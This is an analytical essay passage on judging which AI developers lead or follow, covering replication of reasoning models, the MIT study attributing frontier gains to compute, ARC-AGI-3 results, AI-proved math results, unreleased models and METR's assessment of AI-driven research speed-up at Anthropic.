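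Newer evidence makes the base model look even more important. In 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found a strong link between pretraining loss and later results. This link fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but we would also expect it if better base models could learn more new things. For R1-Zero, the case that reinforcement learning amplified existing abilities is stronger than the case that it created new ones, though the general question is still open.

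### AlphaFold 2 and o1

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within seven months. DeepMind then published its full method, so anyone could see which parts of the design the two programs shared.

OpenAI has never published the full method behind o1, so rivals' later releases are the only replication available. After DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released reasoning models, nobody could reasonably think that o1's results depended on something only OpenAI could do. This evidence is weaker if a rival trained on the leader's outputs, because its success then depends partly on the model it is supposed to replicate.

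But a rival can reach the same score in a different way. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The figure for o1 is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek got a similar result with a tenth of the compute, so we can't use R1 to confirm how much compute o1 needed.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried grading each step of the model's reasoning and searching through many partial answers, as game-playing programs do. It gave up on both methods but cautioned that others might make them work. R1 shows that a developer can match o1 without these methods, but not whether OpenAI used them.

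A rival's failure to reproduce a result is even less informative. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, the ByteDance team's score of 30% might have looked like evidence that 47% was impossible.

### What fully open models allow

A few developers publish much more than weights. The research institute Ai2 releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can check things they have to take on trust with DeepSeek. For example, they can count the training tokens or search the training data for paraphrased test questions. They can also change one part of the training process and train again from an intermediate version.

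Researchers could also estimate how much distillation contributed to Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in training text by removing the distilled data, retraining a small version and measuring how much of the reduction disappears. With a closed model, they can only guess how much distillation contributed.

Open data would also help settle the argument about reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues had to infer from the models' behavior what Alibaba had put in Qwen's pretraining data. With Olmo 3, researchers can inspect the pretraining data directly. *DAPO* is only partly open by this standard. The team released its code and 17,000 training questions, but it built on Qwen2.5, so the same uncertainty about pretraining data applies to its results.

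Fully open models are not at the frontier, so tests on them can show that a technique works without showing how much a leading developer gained from it.

### Testing an efficiency claim

Suppose a developer says that its new optimiser halves the compute needed for a given capability. An outsider would have to train models with the old and new optimisers and calculate

efficiency gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new one

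for the same result. Both sets of models need the same training text, or better data could account for the gain. The compute has to include any answers that the method generates and discards. The researcher should also spend as much effort tuning the old method as the new one. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO looked much worse than GRPO until someone tuned it.

The researcher then has to repeat the comparison at several scales. The gain might be 2× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.6× at 10²⁰ and 1.3× at 10²¹. The claim would then be true for the smallest models, but if the decline continued, the gain would almost disappear at 10²². A gain can also grow with scale, as the Transformer's did, and a single small test would then underestimate it.

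Finally, a replication should test the models on held-out problems in several subjects and measure their loss. Thirty AIME problems are too few to detect a modest gain, and a technique may help only with mathematics. Repeating each run with a different random starting point would show how much the results vary by chance.

Much of this is affordable. At V3's pretraining speed and $2 per GPU hour, a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,700, so three runs with each optimiser would cost around $10,000. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million, so for the largest models outsiders will usually have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

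## What does leading require that catching up does not?

Few organisations can spend $170 million on a single training run. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), all at MIT, conclude that leading depends mostly on spending at this scale. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Using the same equation, they find that methods matter far more below the frontier.

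### How the MIT study separates compute from methods

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses, converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

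The period term covers methods shared across the industry. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

Every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing another term by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. For example, the term for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.69 higher than the term for the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Progress in shared methods between those periods therefore raised scores as much as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times as much compute would have. The midpoints of the periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year, close to what Ho and colleagues found for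 pretraining.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even after controlling for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The estimates for the leading closed companies are much less certain. The developer terms work out to about 10× for OpenAI and 9× for Anthropic, but their standard errors are almost as large as the terms. The study therefore doesn't establish whether either company had better methods than a small developer.

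### Why the same gain looks large for followers and small for leaders

Mertens and colleagues then compared two pairs of models. The first pair is Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods. Both models in the second pair scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 is an early model, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest later model from a major developer to reach that score. The table shows how much each factor changed the log-odds.

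| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared methods added 0.7 in both cases. That gain looks minor at the frontier because compute also grew 5,000-fold. Together, the two factors multiplied effective compute by 37,500, and compute accounts for 81% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. For Minitron, compute fell, so methods had to make up for the whole loss.

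This would happen with any set of models. If the score stays fixed, so does effective compute, and any fall in training compute has to come from something else. A follower can therefore report a huge saving from better methods in the same year that a leader advances mainly by spending more.

When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 8,000-fold. That figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on the one model that reached this low score with the least compute. Models differ enormously in efficiency, so that model, out of several hundred, is likely to be an extreme case.

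The equation also assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. If a method helps large models more than small ones, the equation attributes the extra benefit to compute.

### How far to trust the 80% to 90%

The largest problem is GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The study uses LifeArchitect.ai's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which is Epoch AI's highest for any model. It also looks physically implausible. Even if GPT-4.5 was trained on 100,000 chips for 165 days, the top of Epoch AI's range, each chip would have needed to perform 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is above the theoretical maximum for the chips that trained V3, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

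Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, and when they repeated the analysis without them, compute still came out as the main driver. But the top model in the smaller sample is DeepSeek V3, and its compute is wrong too. The study lists 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, the figure we get by counting all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones. That would be 80 times Llama 2 70B's compute, but the real figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, the extra compute explains only about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2, and methods and data explain the rest.

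The study's results for large models support the same conclusion. Among the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, or about half if GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute the study assumes. Shared methods for these large models were worth about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one, although 61 models are too few for a precise figure.

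The developer term also includes the benefit of "teacher models", so some of what the study counts as efficiency is distillation. Nvidia made Minitron, for example, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, and the study's compute figure leaves out the original's training. The 50-fold saving is real for someone who already has the larger model, but it overstates how much training methods improved.

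MMLU-Pro is also only one benchmark. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, with a share of 73%, compared with 75% on MMLU-Pro. Shared methods were worth 11×, and the efficiency gap between models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Methods seem to matter more for a specialised skill, which fits the pattern of followers leading in single fields.

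Finally, the sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. Including these models made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale was still the most important factor. Five months after the sample ends, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI found had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline in training compute, and its estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it did.

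Compute is probably the largest single requirement for leading, but an estimate of 80% to 90% for its share is likely too high. More compute doesn't guarantee a lead, since Grok 4 used far more of it than GPT-5 and was no better.

### A test that no model could do

Results can identify a leader more directly than spending can, especially results that no other model has achieved. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

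A first success on such a test is strong evidence because a follower's usual advantages are missing. Nobody has shown that the task is possible for a model, and no successful model exists to learn from. ARC Prize's *Results* page records how quickly this changed in 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
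| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, updated | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100% |

OpenAI's score on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose by 2.5 points between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, while its score on the newer ARC-AGI-3 rose by 92 points. Anyone following only the older test would have missed the year's largest advance on this kind of puzzle.

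DeepSeek's result shows how a gap in months can mislead. GPT-5.6 passed 5% on ARC-AGI-3 on 9 July, and DeepSeek did so on 17 October, just over three months later. But OpenAI went from 8% to almost 100% in the following eight weeks, and DeepSeek had not begun to repeat that jump. V4.1 Flash may not be the strongest Chinese model for these games, since ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Kimi K3.

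The near-perfect scores depend on the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one, for about $19,000.

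ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard setup compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The choice of setup can change which model ranks higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter posts of November 2026 give standard-setup scores of 79% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the reverse of their order in the table.

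In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so its success did not come just from trying many moves. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't regard the model as generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Once one model has succeeded, others can follow quickly. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the 25 public games in August. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% by learning from manuals the first agent produced. This is a software company's own experiment on public games, so it is weak evidence about hidden ones. But Gemini did almost as well without having to discover the rules for itself, which shows how much of a leader's work a follower can avoid.

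A record also identifies a leader only temporarily. Anthropic held the highest score for less than six weeks before GPT-6 passed it, and Google came within three points of GPT-6 six weeks later. By November three companies had scored above 97%, and the benchmark could distinguish them only in the standard setup.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics is in one respect an even better test of leadership, because no answer exists for a model to memorise or a follower to copy. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar, in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

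Two days earlier, Anthropic had posted a five-page paper by an internal Claude model on the invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, not counting the subspace that contains only zero. Claude proved that the answer is no by building an operator that has no such subspace.

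Outsiders can check such a result without access to the model. Computer proof checkers have verified the main result of both projects, so the models' secrecy and the developers' interest in the outcome are no reason to doubt the proofs. Benchmark scores for an unreleased model have no equivalent safeguard.

These successes were part of a wider trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. This was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, so the models were doing more than searching for exceptions.

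Proofs are less useful for ranking the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic solved different problems within three days of each other, and we can't tell from either result which company has the better model. Developers also choose which problems to attempt and rarely publish their failures. Unless they report their attempts and compute, we can't distinguish a company that solved one problem in a thousand attempts from one that solved the only problem it tried.

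A model that leads in mathematics may not lead in other work. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Another, slower sign of leadership is a new method that others copy, but it counts only if the method also produced a result that others couldn't yet match. OpenAI's reasoning models meet this standard, but DeepSeek's MLA doesn't because it didn't put DeepSeek ahead in capability.

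### Why public releases understate the lead

The two mathematical results came from models that the public cannot use, so anyone comparing released models at the start of December would have left both out.

A follower that matched Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to everyone, could have seemed level with the company while being well behind Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The company had fitted a line through its earlier leading models, which gained 13.6 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

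Public releases can also hide a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the latest internal models rule out that reading and raise the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

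Followers might also hold back strong models, but Chinese companies that publish their weights have less reason to delay a release, and a company short of chips has less capacity to run a large private model for its own research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about unreleased models comes from METR, which sent staff to work at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI in research. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

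METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3× or 3×. For the public part of its case, METR compared the slope of scores on Anthropic's internal index before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

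METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI doing research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though other causes probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

This bears directly on the MIT result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that methods supply only part of the growth in effective compute, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and methods used to supply half the growth (on a logarithmic scale), methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

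If compute had supplied 80% to 90% of the growth, methods would now have to be improving 6 to 11 times as fast as before. That is possible, but a smaller share for compute is more plausible, and the errors in the study's compute figures also suggest a smaller share.

Cotra also estimates that improving methods three times as fast with the same compute takes 3², or nine, times as much research work, using a simple model where researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. If these figures are even roughly right, leading now depends partly on having a strong private model for research and enough compute to run it and test the ideas it produces. Followers can buy access only to the leader's public models.

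The evidence has serious limits, however. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers. This suggests that the company believes it has methods its competitors lack, but nobody outside can check whether it does.

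The evidence that remains public is less conclusive. Reasonable choices in the analysis give speed-ups from 1.1× to 2.9×. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4×. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Many of the benchmarks behind the index are nearly saturated. They are also mostly internal, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

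Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

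METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving, not how far ahead it was. Showing that Anthropic was pulling away from DeepSeek or OpenAI would require comparable internal data from those companies.

### What would show that a follower had taken the lead

If a Chinese model had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, when the best American models scored below 1%, that would have been strong evidence of a lead in this kind of reasoning. Nobody could have explained the result away by pointing to costs or distillation, because there was no successful model to distil. A score of 100% today would show only that the developer had caught up.

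A follower claiming a broad lead would need several such results in different fields, on held-out tests and with the same setup for every model. K3's first place in front-end coding was a lead in only one field. Good tests for this are also becoming scarce. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even for public models.

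Open problems in mathematics could provide some of the missing evidence. If DeepSeek or Moonshot published computer-checked solutions to several well-known problems that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried and failed to solve, mathematicians could confirm the solutions even if they distrusted the company's benchmarks. But the American companies would have to disclose their failed attempts, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they had tried those problems.

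Leading developers would also start copying the follower's methods to catch up, and they would take months to match its results. If they matched those results within a week, they probably already had models that good.

A follower whose model beats every released model leads the public frontier, but unreleased models make it harder to prove that it leads overall. An evaluator would have to compare its model with other companies' best internal models on the same date, using the same hidden questions. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes grant that kind of access. But if the company can redact the results, the public may get a ranking without the evidence behind it.
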